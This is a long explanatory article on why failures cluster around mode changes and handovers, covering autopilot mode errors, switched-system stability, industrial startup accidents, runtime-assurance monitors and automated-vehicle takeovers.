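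The climb had only 3 fatal accidents, but 347 people died in them, more than in any other phase. All but one of those deaths came from two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019. In both, an automatic function responding to a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. The function worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off, so a crew could activate it without knowing by retracting the flaps or disconnecting the autopilot. The sensor was already giving a false reading, but the reading became deadly only when this change of mode activated the function.

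### How an autopilot changes mode

The autopilot steers the aircraft, and the autothrottle sets the engine power. Pilots use buttons and knobs on a panel to choose what each should do. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008), an article in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, quotes Boeing researchers who put the number of modes on a typical airliner at about 25, counting those for thrust, direction and height. In vertical speed mode, for example, the autopilot holds a chosen rate of climb or descent. In vertical navigation mode it follows a profile of heights and speeds from the flight management system, the computer that holds the flight plan.

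Some mode changes happen without anyone pressing a button. A pilot can "arm" a mode, which then takes over when a condition is met, such as reaching a selected height. The automation can also drop a mode it can't maintain. For example, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group describes how vertical navigation can switch from following the planned path to holding a speed because the aircraft can't stay on the path.

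The only sign of a mode change may be a few letters at the top of the pilot's main display. Typically, active modes appear in green with armed modes in white below them, and a box appears briefly around a new mode. FAA guidance suggests that such highlighting last about ten seconds.

Confidential pilot reports to NASA, quoted by Rosenkrans, show how easily crews can miss a mode change. In one, a first officer cleaning the controls with a wet wipe accidentally switched the autopilot out of altitude hold, and the aircraft climbed about 250 feet before an alarm sounded. In another, turbulence from the aircraft ahead caused a 737's autopilot to drop out of the mode that was turning it onto a new heading. Neither pilot noticed until a controller intervened, when the aircraft was about 70 degrees off course. Both aircraft were high up, and both crews had time to correct the error.

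### Two stalls, at different heights

In November 1979, an Aeromexico DC-10 was climbing over Luxembourg. The autopilot was controlling airspeed by raising or lowering the nose, while the autothrottle kept the engines at a fixed setting. In a passage quoted in the same article, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructs what probably went wrong.

The captain set 320 knots in the autothrottle's speed window and may also have pulled the knob, deliberately or by accident. Pulling it would have switched the autothrottle from holding an engine setting to holding an airspeed. The autopilot would then have dropped its own airspeed mode, presumably so that the two systems did not both control speed, and reverted to vertical speed mode. From then on it held a rate of climb. As the air thinned, the engines could no longer supply enough thrust for that climb. The autopilot kept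 raising the nose to maintain the rate of climb, the aircraft slowed down, and the wings stalled, losing much of their lift.

One movement of a knob on the autothrottle probably changed the autopilot's mode too. Each mode worked as designed, but the autopilot should not have been holding a fixed rate of climb at that height. The DC-10 fell about 11,000 feet before the crew regained control, and they then flew on to Miami.

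On Asiana flight 214's approach to San Francisco in 2013, the pilot flying pulled the thrust levers back to idle, and the Boeing 777's autothrottle changed to HOLD, a mode that does not control airspeed. Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* lists the flight as a standard example of a crew losing track of falling speed. The pilots began to climb away only when they were below 100 feet. The aircraft hit a seawall short of the runway, and three people died.

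In both cases the automation stopped protecting the aircraft's speed after a pilot moved a control, and the crew did not realise in time. The DC-10 had enough height to recover, but the 777 was too low, and the mode error led to a fatal accident.

A mode error at high altitude can still end in a crash. In 2004 the pilots of Pinnacle Airlines flight 3701 climbed to 41,000 feet in vertical speed mode, which left their jet dangerously slow, and it crashed in Missouri. The NTSB called this a misuse of automation. But the autopilot was in the mode the pilots had chosen, so this was a mode error without an unexpected mode change.

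### How often mode errors appear in accidents

In 1994 an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya in Japan, partly because the crew and the autopilot were making opposing control inputs. A 1996 FAA report attributed poor mode awareness to inconspicuous displays, modes that changed without a direct command, the growing number of modes, and names that differed between aircraft types. Manufacturers and airlines then improved some displays and gave pilots more training, and some airlines told crews to call out every mode change. In 2013 the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group judged that these measures had only partly succeeded.

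The group coded the errors in 26 accident reports, 20 reports of major incidents and 734 incident reports from pilots. The main text of its report says that mode selection errors were cited in 27 per cent of the accidents, which would be 7 of the 26, but an appendix says that only two were identified in the accidents. The table beside that statement lists two kinds of error, so "two" may mean kinds rather than accidents, but the report doesn't make this clear. The official investigations of the 20 major incidents identified no mode selection errors, although pilots described several in their own reports.

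Even 7 in 26 would be an overestimate for accidents in general, because the group chose only accidents that involved control of the flight path or of the aircraft's speed and height, which excluded runway collisions, for example. On the other hand, the group warned that investigators may not have had the data to spot a mode error. The category also covers only pilots who selected the wrong mode or failed to select the right one, so it could miss cases in which the automation changed mode by itself. In 46 per cent of the accidents, the automation did something that the pilots did not expect or could not explain, but some of those surprises had nothing to do with modes.

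Other problems were more common than mode selection errors. More than 60 per cent of the accidents involved a mistake in flying by hand, and these mistakes tended to occur together with difficulty flying manually after the automation had been in control. This suggests that the handover from autopilot to pilot may matter more than a change between autopilot modes.

None of these percentages shows how much an error raises the risk of an accident, because that depends on how often pilots make the same error on flights that end safely. Investigators cited aircraft malfunctions in 15 per cent of the accidents, but the cockpit observers recorded them on about 20 per cent of normal flights. Failures to check the other pilot's entries and actions appeared in almost 60 per cent of the accidents, more than twice the share on observed flights. There seems to be no figure from normal flights for mode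 selection errors, since the group added that category to the ones the observers normally used.

### What pilots miss

Experiments give a better idea of how often pilots lose track of the mode. Two Boeing researchers, Daniel Boorman and Randall Mumaw, wrote in a 2004 paper quoted by Rosenkrans that pilots miss 30 to 40 per cent of announced mode changes. Rosenkrans also describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots hadn't asked for. The display announced each change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path.

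Most missed mode changes must be harmless, though. If each of the 33.1 million flights in 2025 had just one announced mode change and pilots missed 30 per cent of them, they would have missed about 10 million in a year with three fatal accidents. Real flights have many more changes than that. Better displays may have reduced the share that pilots miss since 2004, but missed changes would still be common unless that share had become tiny.

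In 2007, Nadine Sarter, Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published a larger experiment that recorded where pilots were looking. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) evidently describes the same study, when the analysis was just beginning. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines made a one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers changed the runway and the altitude restrictions, had controllers send the aircraft off its programmed route, and displayed a false mode three times to see whether the pilots would notice.

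In one test, the simulated 747 was cruising in a vertical navigation mode that holds the current altitude, so it would not start down when it reached the planned point for descent. According to Mumaw and Billman, only 4 of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode before that point. Of the other 16, nine looked at the display while it showed the wrong mode and did nothing. Many of those who failed to descend on time were surprised and did not understand why the aircraft had stayed level.

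This fits the hidden-fault explanation quite closely. The wrong mode made no difference during cruise, because the aircraft was supposed to stay level anyway. The problem appeared only when it was time to descend, so a record of the flight would show the failure at that point, although the error had been there for some time.

Eye tracking can't show whether the nine pilots failed to take in what they were looking at or read it correctly without knowing what it meant for the descent. Mumaw and Billman add that a pilot's mind can wander while the eyes stay on an instrument, and that pilots can notice some movements out of the corner of the eye. They recommend also recording what pilots do and say, and testing what pilots know about the modes.

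A low share of looking time is therefore hard to interpret. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) compared studies of airline pilots in realistic simulators. During approaches with the autopilot on, pilots spent 2 to 5 per cent of the time looking at the mode display. At 2 per cent, a pilot would look at it for an average of a fifth of a second during the ten seconds that a new mode is highlighted. A pilot who expects the change may need only a glance, so such a low share is not necessarily a sign of neglect. In one study of Airbus A320 crews who broke off a landing and climbed away, the share rose to 16 per cent, so pilots do look more when they have reason to.

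Airliners have a second pilot partly to catch what the first one misses. In *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, Jarvis (2017) found signs that the monitoring pilot's attention paralleled the flying pilot's instead of complementing it. Two pilots who each missed 35 per cent of mode changes would both miss only about 12 per cent if their misses were independent, but 35 per cent if they always missed the same changes.

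Telling pilots to look at the display more often is unlikely to be enough to prevent mode confusion. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found from observers' accounts of ordinary flights that calling out and cross-checking modes did not fully protect crews from it. The crews who avoided confusion had worked out beforehand what the aircraft would do in each mode, and had briefed each other in more detail than the procedures required. Several airlines told the group that they had put too much emphasis on mode awareness and not enough on the broader job of managing the flight path.

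## Why can a system fail while switching between two modes that each work?

A change of mode can cause a failure even when nothing is broken and everyone knows which mode is running. Mathematicians can prove that switching between two stable modes at the wrong moments can drive a system out of bounds. But the industrial accidents below happened because something that suited the old mode did not suit the new one, such as a gauge with too short a range or a standby vessel that nobody had checked.

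### Two stable systems that diverge together

In control theory, a switched system is a set of systems with a rule for switching between them. It is stable if it returns to its target after a disturbance. *Basic problems in stability and design of switched systems* (Liberzon and Morse, 1999) divides the theory into three problems: whether the system is stable however it switches, whether it is stable under some useful class of switching, and how to find switching that makes it stable.

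In a standard example, x and y are the distances of two quantities from their targets, and each mode sets how fast they change (x′ and y′, per second):

Mode 1: x′ = −0.1x + y, y′ = −10x − 0.1y

Mode 2: x′ = −0.1x + 10y, y′ = −x − 0.1y

In matrix form these are A1 = [−0.1, 1; −10, −0.1] and A2 = [−0.1, 10; −1, −0.1]. On a graph of x against y, each mode moves the state clockwise around the target in a slowly shrinking spiral. A full turn takes about two seconds and brings the state 18 per cent closer to the target. Each spiral is about three times as long in one direction as in the other, with mode 1's stretched vertically and mode 2's horizontally.

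Now suppose the system uses mode 1 when x and y have opposite signs and mode 2 when they have the same sign. The table shows how the distance from the target changes, starting from x = 1, y = 0.

| Time (seconds) | Mode 1 alone | Mode 2 alone | Switching by sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 9.1 |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.27 | 27 |
| 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 82 |

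Mode 1 on its own triples the distance in the first quarter turn, then shrinks it by a larger factor in the next. The switching rule changes from mode 1 to mode 2 just before mode 1's shrinking quarter, at the start of mode 2's growing quarter. Each quarter turn therefore multiplies the distance by √10 × e^(−0.05), or about 3.

No part of this system is faulty and neither mode has thin margins, so the switching itself causes the failure. But switching can also help. If the two modes swap places in the rule, the distance falls to 30 per cent of its previous value at every quarter turn. After two seconds it is less than 1 per cent of what it was, much smaller than under either mode alone. Lin and Antsaklis (2009) point out in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems* that careful switching can even stabilise a system whose modes are all unstable.

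### Waiting between switches

Lin and Antsaklis describe the growth as energy that frequent switching adds before the system can absorb it. The simplest remedy is to stay in each mode for a minimum time, called the dwell time. If every mode is exponentially stable, meaning that disturbances die away at least as fast as some fixed percentage per second, then some dwell time is always long enough.

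In the example, a stay of τ seconds in one mode multiplies the distance by √10 × e^(−0.1τ) in the worst case. The √10 comes from the stretched spiral and the exponential from the damping. The product is below 1, so the distance shrinks, when τ is more than 10 × ln √10, or 11.5 seconds, which is nearly six full turns. Switching slightly more often, every 11.42 seconds, at the worst points of the spiral would still push the state outwards by about 1 per cent each time.

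A system can remain stable despite a few quick switches if it stays in one mode long enough at other times to make up for them. Engineers express this with an average dwell time τₐ, requiring that the number of switches up to time t not exceed N₀ + t/τₐ, where N₀ allows for bursts of switching. But stability only describes where the system ends up. One bad turn in the example multiplies the state's distance from equilibrium by 82, and a real vessel might rupture long before the state came back.

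Dwell time is also awkward in an emergency, since an operator whose reactor is overheating can't wait 11.5 seconds after the last switch. One way to guarantee stability while allowing a switch at any moment is to find a common Lyapunov function, a single energy-like quantity that falls in every mode until the system reaches its target. If such a function exists, no sequence of switches can make the system diverge. The simplest kind is quadratic, built from squares and products of the variables. Lin and Antsaklis give a pair of modes that has no common quadratic function but is still stable under any switching, so an engineer who tried only quadratic functions would reject a safe design.

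*Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) gives each mode its own function. If the value of that function is lower every time the system enters the mode than when the system last left it, a system that starts close enough to its target stays close. *Multiple Lyapunov functions and other analysis tools for switched and hybrid systems* (Branicky, 1998) presents the method at journal length.

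The example fails this test. For mode 1 we can use 10x² + y², which falls from 10 to 9.1 during the first quarter turn. Mode 2 then runs for half a second, and the value is 820 when mode 1 returns. A guard that enforced Branicky's condition would have blocked the switch back to mode 1 and left mode 2 running, and the distance would have shrunk by more than two-thirds within another half second. A rule based on the state can therefore be much quicker than a fixed wait of 11.5 seconds.

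Testing can't replace a proof of stability here. *Hybrid Dynamical Systems* first requires every mode to be stable, but that isn't enough. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) reports that a system can settle down under every repeating pattern of switching and still not be stable under arbitrary switching. A test team could therefore run a machine through every possible loop of modes and wrongly pass it.

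An exact answer is possible for systems with only two variables. In *Stability and Bifurcations of Planar Switched Linear and Homogeneous Systems*, Shevchenko and Liu (2026) show that the worst possible switching among any finite number of modes changes mode only on certain lines through the target, which leaves a finite number of combinations to check. In the example, those lines lie within a degree of the axes, so switching by sign is close to the worst possible rule. For larger systems, exact conditions exist but are often too hard to check, and engineers mostly rely on tests that are easier to apply but reject some safe designs.

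### A controller with an out-of-date memory

In the example, x and y change continuously through each switch. Many real controllers also store values that may be wrong when the controller takes over. The usual industrial controller keeps a running total of past error, called the integral, and uses it to find the valve position that holds the plant at its target. If the controller's output has no effect on the plant, because an operator is working the valve by hand or the valve is already fully open, the error persists and the total keeps growing, which engineers call windup.

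Suppose an operator holds a furnace by hand at 690 degrees while the automatic controller's target is 700. The controller's integral term adds 0.1 percentage points of valve opening per minute for each degree of error, so after an hour it has added 60 unneeded points. When the operator switches to automatic, the fuel valve swings open. The integral term shrinks only once the furnace is above its target, and at 20 degrees too hot it takes half an hour to lose those 60 points.

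Control Global's *The power of external-reset feedback* adds that repeated windup can leave a plant cycling endlessly, and that no adjustment of the controller's settings will cure it. The control structure has to change. *Integral Windup and Bumpless Transfer*, an online teaching text, suggests limiting the controller's output and, where possible, measuring the valve's actual position. The controller can then base its total on that position instead of the one it last requested.

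"Bumpless transfer" means changing controllers without a jolt. Yamé and Kinnaert (2007), in *On Bumps and Reduction of Switching Transients in Multicontroller Systems*, argue that matching the two controllers' outputs at the moment of the change, so that the valve doesn't jump, is the wrong target, because a plant can behave badly even after a smooth change and the new mode may require a sudden jump. They compare the real plant with an imaginary one that the new controller has been running all along. The disturbance after the switch depends on the difference between the two at that moment, including the difference in the controller's memory. An idle controller's memory has no relation to what the plant has been doing, because its output never reached the plant.

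One solution is to give all the controllers one shared memory and feed it the input that the plant actually receives. Each controller then reads the same stored numbers in a different way. Ten controllers that each needed three numbers of memory would need six in total instead of thirty. The shared memory also keeps idle controllers from drifting.

Bumpless transfer doesn't prevent the instability in the two-mode example, which has no controller memory to correct. Yamé and Kinnaert assume somebody has already designed a safe rule for when to switch.

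### Equipment and procedures that suited another mode

In March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit with a 170-foot distillation tower. The tower's level gauge covered only about the bottom 9 feet. That was enough in steady running, because the liquid stayed near the middle of the gauge's range. The startup procedure required operators to keep it there too, and to let liquid out as more came in. Instead, they filled the tower past the top of the range, as earlier crews had often done, because too low a level could damage the furnace. Then they pumped in liquid for about three hours with the outlet closed.

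By early afternoon the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the gauge showed less than 10 feet and falling. The gauge measured the upward push of the liquid on a float. Once the liquid covered the float, the reading depended on the liquid's density, which fell as it warmed. A separate high-level alarm did not sound. The tower overflowed through its relief system into an old vent stack, the vapour caught fire, and 15 people died.

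The crew did not follow the procedure, which mattered most on a plant whose gauge could not show the effect. Earlier crews had done the same without bad consequences.

CCPS's *Startup Hazards* (December 2005), a one-page bulletin for plant workers, lists several reasons why a startup needs more care than routine running, including vague instructions, valves left in the wrong position, manual steps that operators have little practice with, and tiredness after long hours during the shutdown. The operator at the Texas City control panel had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. Better automation may make the lack of practice worse. Clarke notes that operators on modern plants can now work for years without seeing a startup or an emergency.

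At the Williams plant in Geismar, Louisiana, the problem was in the equipment about to take over. A distillation column there had two reboilers, heat exchangers that used hot water to boil propane. The original design ran both at once, but Williams later added valves so that workers could clean one while the other kept the column running. According to Clarke, those valves could also cut a reboiler off from the pressure relief system.

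Reboiler A had been running for 16 months by June 2013, and B was standing by, clean and supposedly filled with nitrogen. B was actually full of liquid propane, which had leaked in or entered when someone opened a valve by mistake. The hot-water flow was falling, and a supervisor judged that the plant should switch to B. The supervisor had to refer the decision to the operations manager, who wasn't available, and so went back to look into the flow problem. Someone then apparently opened the hot-water valves to B while its propane valves were still shut. The trapped liquid expanded as it heated, and three minutes later the reboiler burst. Two people died, including the supervisor.

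The plant had no written procedure for switching reboilers and no interlock on the valves. A 2006 hazard review had recognised that a reboiler could overpressure, but the follow-up dealt only with the one in use. Reboiler B was much like an idle controller with an out-of-date memory. Its contents had changed over 16 months, but the people about to use it assumed they were the same as at the start. Checking the contents would have prevented the explosion, whereas switching more slowly would probably only have delayed it.

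A transition can also strain equipment that has been running all along. In eight startup losses, Jarvis and Goddard found that changing conditions had exposed an unnoticed weakness. In two of the losses they studied, however, bolts on a pipe joint worked loose after an operating upset caused severe vibration or made a relief valve chatter, and they could not tell whether the bolting had been inadequate or the shaking would have loosened any bolts.

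Software can carry an assumption from one phase or machine into another. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its launch in June 1996. The official inquiry, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the failure to a function that aligned the navigation unit before lift-off. The function had no use in flight, but on the older Ariane 4 engineers had kept it running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that a late pause in the countdown would not force them to repeat a long alignment. Ariane 5 didn't need this, but it used the same software.

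Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. A number related to that speed exceeded 32,767, the largest value the program could store in the 16 bits it allowed, and the navigation unit shut down. Its backup, which ran identical software, had shut down 72 milliseconds earlier for the same reason. The main computer then treated an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

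The code had worked on Ariane 4. Its programmers had protected four of seven similar number conversions against overflow. They left the other three unprotected to save computing time, because the values could not get large enough to overflow on Ariane 4's flight path. A test of the unit with a simulated Ariane 5 flight path would have revealed the fault on the ground, but nobody ran one. Turning the function off at lift-off would also have saved the rocket.

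### Handing control to something simpler

A backup running the same software did not protect Ariane 5. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), by the computer scientist Lui Sha, describes a different kind of backup, called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller runs the system most of the time because it performs better, while a simple one that engineers can analyse fully stands by. A monitor tracks the system's state and switches to the simple controller while recovery is still possible. Such designs, known generally as runtime assurance, are attractive when the complex controller is a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from data, because engineers usually can't prove what it will do in every situation.

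Proving the simple controller safe isn't enough to make switching to it safe. If mode 2 in the two-mode example were the trusted backup, a monitor that switched by sign would make the system fail, even though mode 2 works when it runs alone.

A warehouse robot moving towards a wall at 4 metres per second needs 4 metres to stop if its simple controller brakes at 2 metres per second squared (4² ÷ (2 × 2)). A monitor must switch to the simple controller earlier than that if it checks only every half second and the complex controller may be accelerating at 1 metre per second squared. Just after a check, the robot could travel 2.1 metres and reach 4.5 metres per second before the next one. It would then need another 5.1 metres to stop, so the monitor has to switch when the robot is 7.2 metres from the wall, nearly twice the original stopping distance.

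The general proof starts from the set of recoverable states, those from which the simple controller can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. At each check, the monitor leaves the complex controller in charge only if nothing that controller could do before the next check would take the system out of the set. Otherwise the simple controller takes over and, by definition, keeps the system recoverable. The system therefore never leaves the set, whatever the complex controller does and however often control switches. If the complex controller is a neural network, engineers only have to prove how far it could move the system between checks.

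The proof depends on the accuracy of its model. A monitor needs sensors that still read correctly near the edge of the recoverable set, and a gauge like the one at Texas City would have shown no sign of trouble. If the simple controller keeps a running total of error, the model must include that total as part of the state. Otherwise the proof covers only a controller that starts with no accumulated error, and the real one may already have a large total when it takes over.

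Staying within limits also doesn't guarantee that a system will complete its task. The robot could approach the wall, brake, return to its complex controller and approach the wall again indefinitely. To prevent this, designers can let the system switch to the simple controller immediately but return to the complex one only when it is well inside the safe region or a minimum time has passed. This gives some of the benefit of a dwell time without delaying the switch to the simple controller in an emergency.

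A cautious monitor sometimes intervenes unnecessarily, which interrupts the work and adds a transition. The automatic ground-avoidance system on US Air Force F-16 fighters deals with this by acting late. It continually calculates whether rolling to wings-level and pulling up hard would still clear the terrain, and takes over only when it is almost too late for that to work. It has saved several pilots, including some who had passed out. But it only has to fly the aircraft away from the ground, after which the pilot can carry on. The robot's simple controller has an even easier task, since a stopped robot is usually safe, whereas a car that stops in a traffic lane may not be.

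## What happens when an automated vehicle hands over control or falls back to a safe stop?

When an automated car reaches the limit of what it can handle, it can either ask a person to take over or bring itself to a stop. Most people respond within a few seconds, but some take much longer, and their steering can stay unsteady for over half a minute. An automatic stop doesn't depend on a driver's reactions, but it requires software that has identified its surroundings correctly, or remote staff who are free to help. In two failures in San Francisco, one of those conditions was not met. There seem to be no published figures for the crash risk of a handover, though the largest driverless fleet has a good overall safety record.

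How a car leaves automated control depends on its level of automation. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road, ready to step in without warning. At level 3, the driver may read or watch a film but has to respond to a takeover request. Within its operating area, a level 4 car needs no driver, so it has to reach a safe state unaided. Engineers call that state a minimal risk condition, and it usually means stopping at the roadside or in the lane.

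### The hardest moments with the least practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why handing control to a human operator is difficult. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, but skills fade without use. An operator who has only watched for years may overcorrect like a beginner and make the process oscillate around its target.

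The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. People who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to act at once can't do that. The automation has usually stopped for a reason, so the operator needs more skill than in normal operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which operators rarely have to step in, may need the most spending on training.

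Bainbridge's argument is about industrial plants and presents no measurements of its own, and its point about fading skills doesn't fit cars well yet. Most people with an automated car still drive by hand on many trips, so they haven't had much chance to lose their skills. Bainbridge expected such a delay, since the first people to monitor automated plants had previously run them by hand. The point about knowing the situation already applies to cars, because the traffic around a car can change completely while its driver reads a page.

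### How long people take to respond

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request, or from the event that makes a takeover necessary, until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies' 520 average takeover times, for different groups and conditions, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

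Much of that spread comes from how much time the drivers had. The slowest group was responding to a 60-second countdown. In experiments that compared long and short time limits, people took 1.35 seconds longer with the long one, and they may have used the extra time to check their mirrors and adjust their position. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds, and having already done one takeover cut the time by one second. Age had no consistent effect. A fast average isn't necessarily good, because people respond fastest in emergencies, when they may also brake or steer too hard.

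Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, removed the time pressure by letting drivers wait until they felt safe. Twenty-six people drove a simulated motorway at 70 mph, and every 30 to 45 seconds a voice told them either to resume control or that automation was available. Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, gives a median takeover time of 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for drivers reading a magazine. The slowest response, almost 26 seconds, came from a driver who wasn't reading.

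A system designed for the median driver would give half of all drivers too little time to take over. Eriksson warns in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) that allowing only seven seconds for a routine handover could make people swerve or brake harshly when there was no danger.

It is less clear how much warning would be enough. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and calculated that the recommended warnings gave drivers an average of 6 seconds beyond a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. They add that drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. The 6-second figure is a weak guide because researchers in eight of the eleven studies listed recommended a warning at least as long as the longest they had tested, and might have recommended more if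 they had tested longer warnings.

Some cars give far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes tests of two real cars in situations their automation could not handle. The takeover request came only about half a second before the cars drifted out of their lanes. A driver who relied on the request would have had almost no chance of responding in time.

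### How long people take to drive well again

Liang and colleagues distinguish between physical readiness and conscious control, which researchers often treat as one event. A driver is physically ready once their hands are on the wheel, but takes conscious control only with the first deliberate input. Researchers commonly count an input as deliberate when the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent, but neither physical readiness nor conscious control shows that the person is driving well.

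In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analysed the steering and gaze of 37 drivers during their first minute of manual driving after the automation switched off in a motorway simulator. It switched off either every six minutes or whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. In both cases, drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to keep steadily to their lane, but their gaze was steadier when the switch came at regular intervals. The table shows how far a car would travel in each of these times.

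| What the researchers measured | Time (seconds) | Distance at 70 mph (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| First input, mean of 520 averages | 2.7 | 85 |
| Takeover without time pressure, median | 4.6 | 140 |
| The same, while reading | 6.1 | 190 |
| Slowest takeover without time pressure | 25.8 | 810 |
| Steady lane keeping | 35–40 | 1,100–1,250 |

The last row shows that drivers were unsteady for more than a kilometre, so a study that stops measuring when the driver first brakes misses most of the transition. Drivers can be unsteady without being unsafe, though, and the row doesn't show that they were in danger over that whole distance.

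Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, recorded 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers using level 2 systems. They examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of these, the minimum time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before.

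Much of this follows from how time to collision is calculated, and is not evidence that handovers are dangerous. A car that is 50 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has 5 seconds to collision. That time keeps falling until the rear car's deceleration is greater than the front car's by at least 10² ÷ 50, or 2 metres per second squared. Braking takes a moment to build up, so the lowest value will often come after the handover even if the driver responds well. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation disengaged.

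The danger also often existed before the handover. In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver acted before the automation disengaged. Wang and Zhou separately reviewed 749 of the most serious cases, and in 323 of them the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In about 30 per cent of those, the recorded data omitted that vehicle, showed it late or did not match the video. Some of these takeovers probably prevented a crash by exposing a fault that had arisen during steady running.

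### What simulators cannot show

Only 5 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues collected used a real car. Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so people may hurry less. Eriksson repeated a simulator experiment with 12 drivers in a Tesla on English motorways, and the median takeover time fell from 4.6 to 3.1 seconds. But the simulator drivers had to press a button on a tablet to take over, while the Tesla drivers could brake, steer or push a stalk. The Tesla drivers also had extra training, so the 1.5-second difference doesn't measure the effect of realism alone.

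Simulator experiments also provide little evidence about rare failures. Participants who get a takeover request every half minute expect one, whereas a driver who has sat idle for two hours may be asleep. Zhang and colleagues point out that reported averages leave out drivers who never respond. The 26 drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment made roughly 620 takeovers in total. If one takeover in 10,000 went badly wrong, there would be a 94 per cent chance of none occurring in an experiment of that size.

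### A car that moved when it should have stayed still

Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, and pointed out that an aircraft in flight can't use it. A car can stop, but it matters where it stops and what it does next.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked but hit her at about 19 mph, then stopped. A moment later it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

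Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to reconstruct the crash, found that the software had classified it as a side impact, which triggered a manoeuvre to clear the lane when the car should have stayed where it was. One of the car's cameras still showed part of the woman's legs, but the software did not recognise them as belonging to a person. The manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet, but it ended early because the wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software treated as a fault in the car.

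The pull-over rule wrongly assumed that the software had correctly identified the type of collision and that nobody was in the car's path. The first stop had left the car in a reasonably safe state, and the second transition, to pulling over, caused the dragging. The proofs behind runtime assurance have the same weakness, because a backup controller can be unsafe if the monitor's information about the situation is wrong.

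Pulling over is sensible after a scrape on a fast road, where another vehicle could hit a stationary car from behind. After a collision on a city street, staying still for an extra minute usually does little harm, while driving over someone can kill them. A better rule would have kept the car still until its sensors confirmed that nobody was in its path or underneath it. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded to collisions.

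### Cars that stayed still when they should have moved

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went out across much of the city. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, were on the streets at the time. Waymo had programmed them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, but a car would sometimes first send a remote employee a request for confirmation.

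Waymo reported that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that the requests backed up, and cars sat in the road waiting for answers. They added to the traffic jams, and Waymo suspended its service that evening.

This fallback depended on an employee usually being free, which is a reasonable expectation if cars run into trouble independently of one another. A power cut gives a whole fleet the same problem at once, and can create a queue for help that no test of a single car at a dark junction would have revealed. Suppose ten employees can each answer two requests a minute, which is plenty when five requests a minute come in. If an outage raises that to 40, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another half hour.

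Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its service and would now adapt them to a larger fleet. It also planned to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Fewer confirmations would shorten the queue, but each one dropped would remove a check on the car's decision at a junction.

### Is there a crash rate per handover?

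US public data provide only part of what is needed to calculate a rate ratio for handovers. Since 2021, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. These include crashes shortly after a handover, but companies don't have to report handovers that end safely.

California collects counts of disengagements from companies that test automated cars with a safety driver. These drivers are trained and are supposed to be watching the road, so their reactions are a poor guide to how ordinary owners would react. Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 disengagements at four manufacturers, less than half the average in the experiments.

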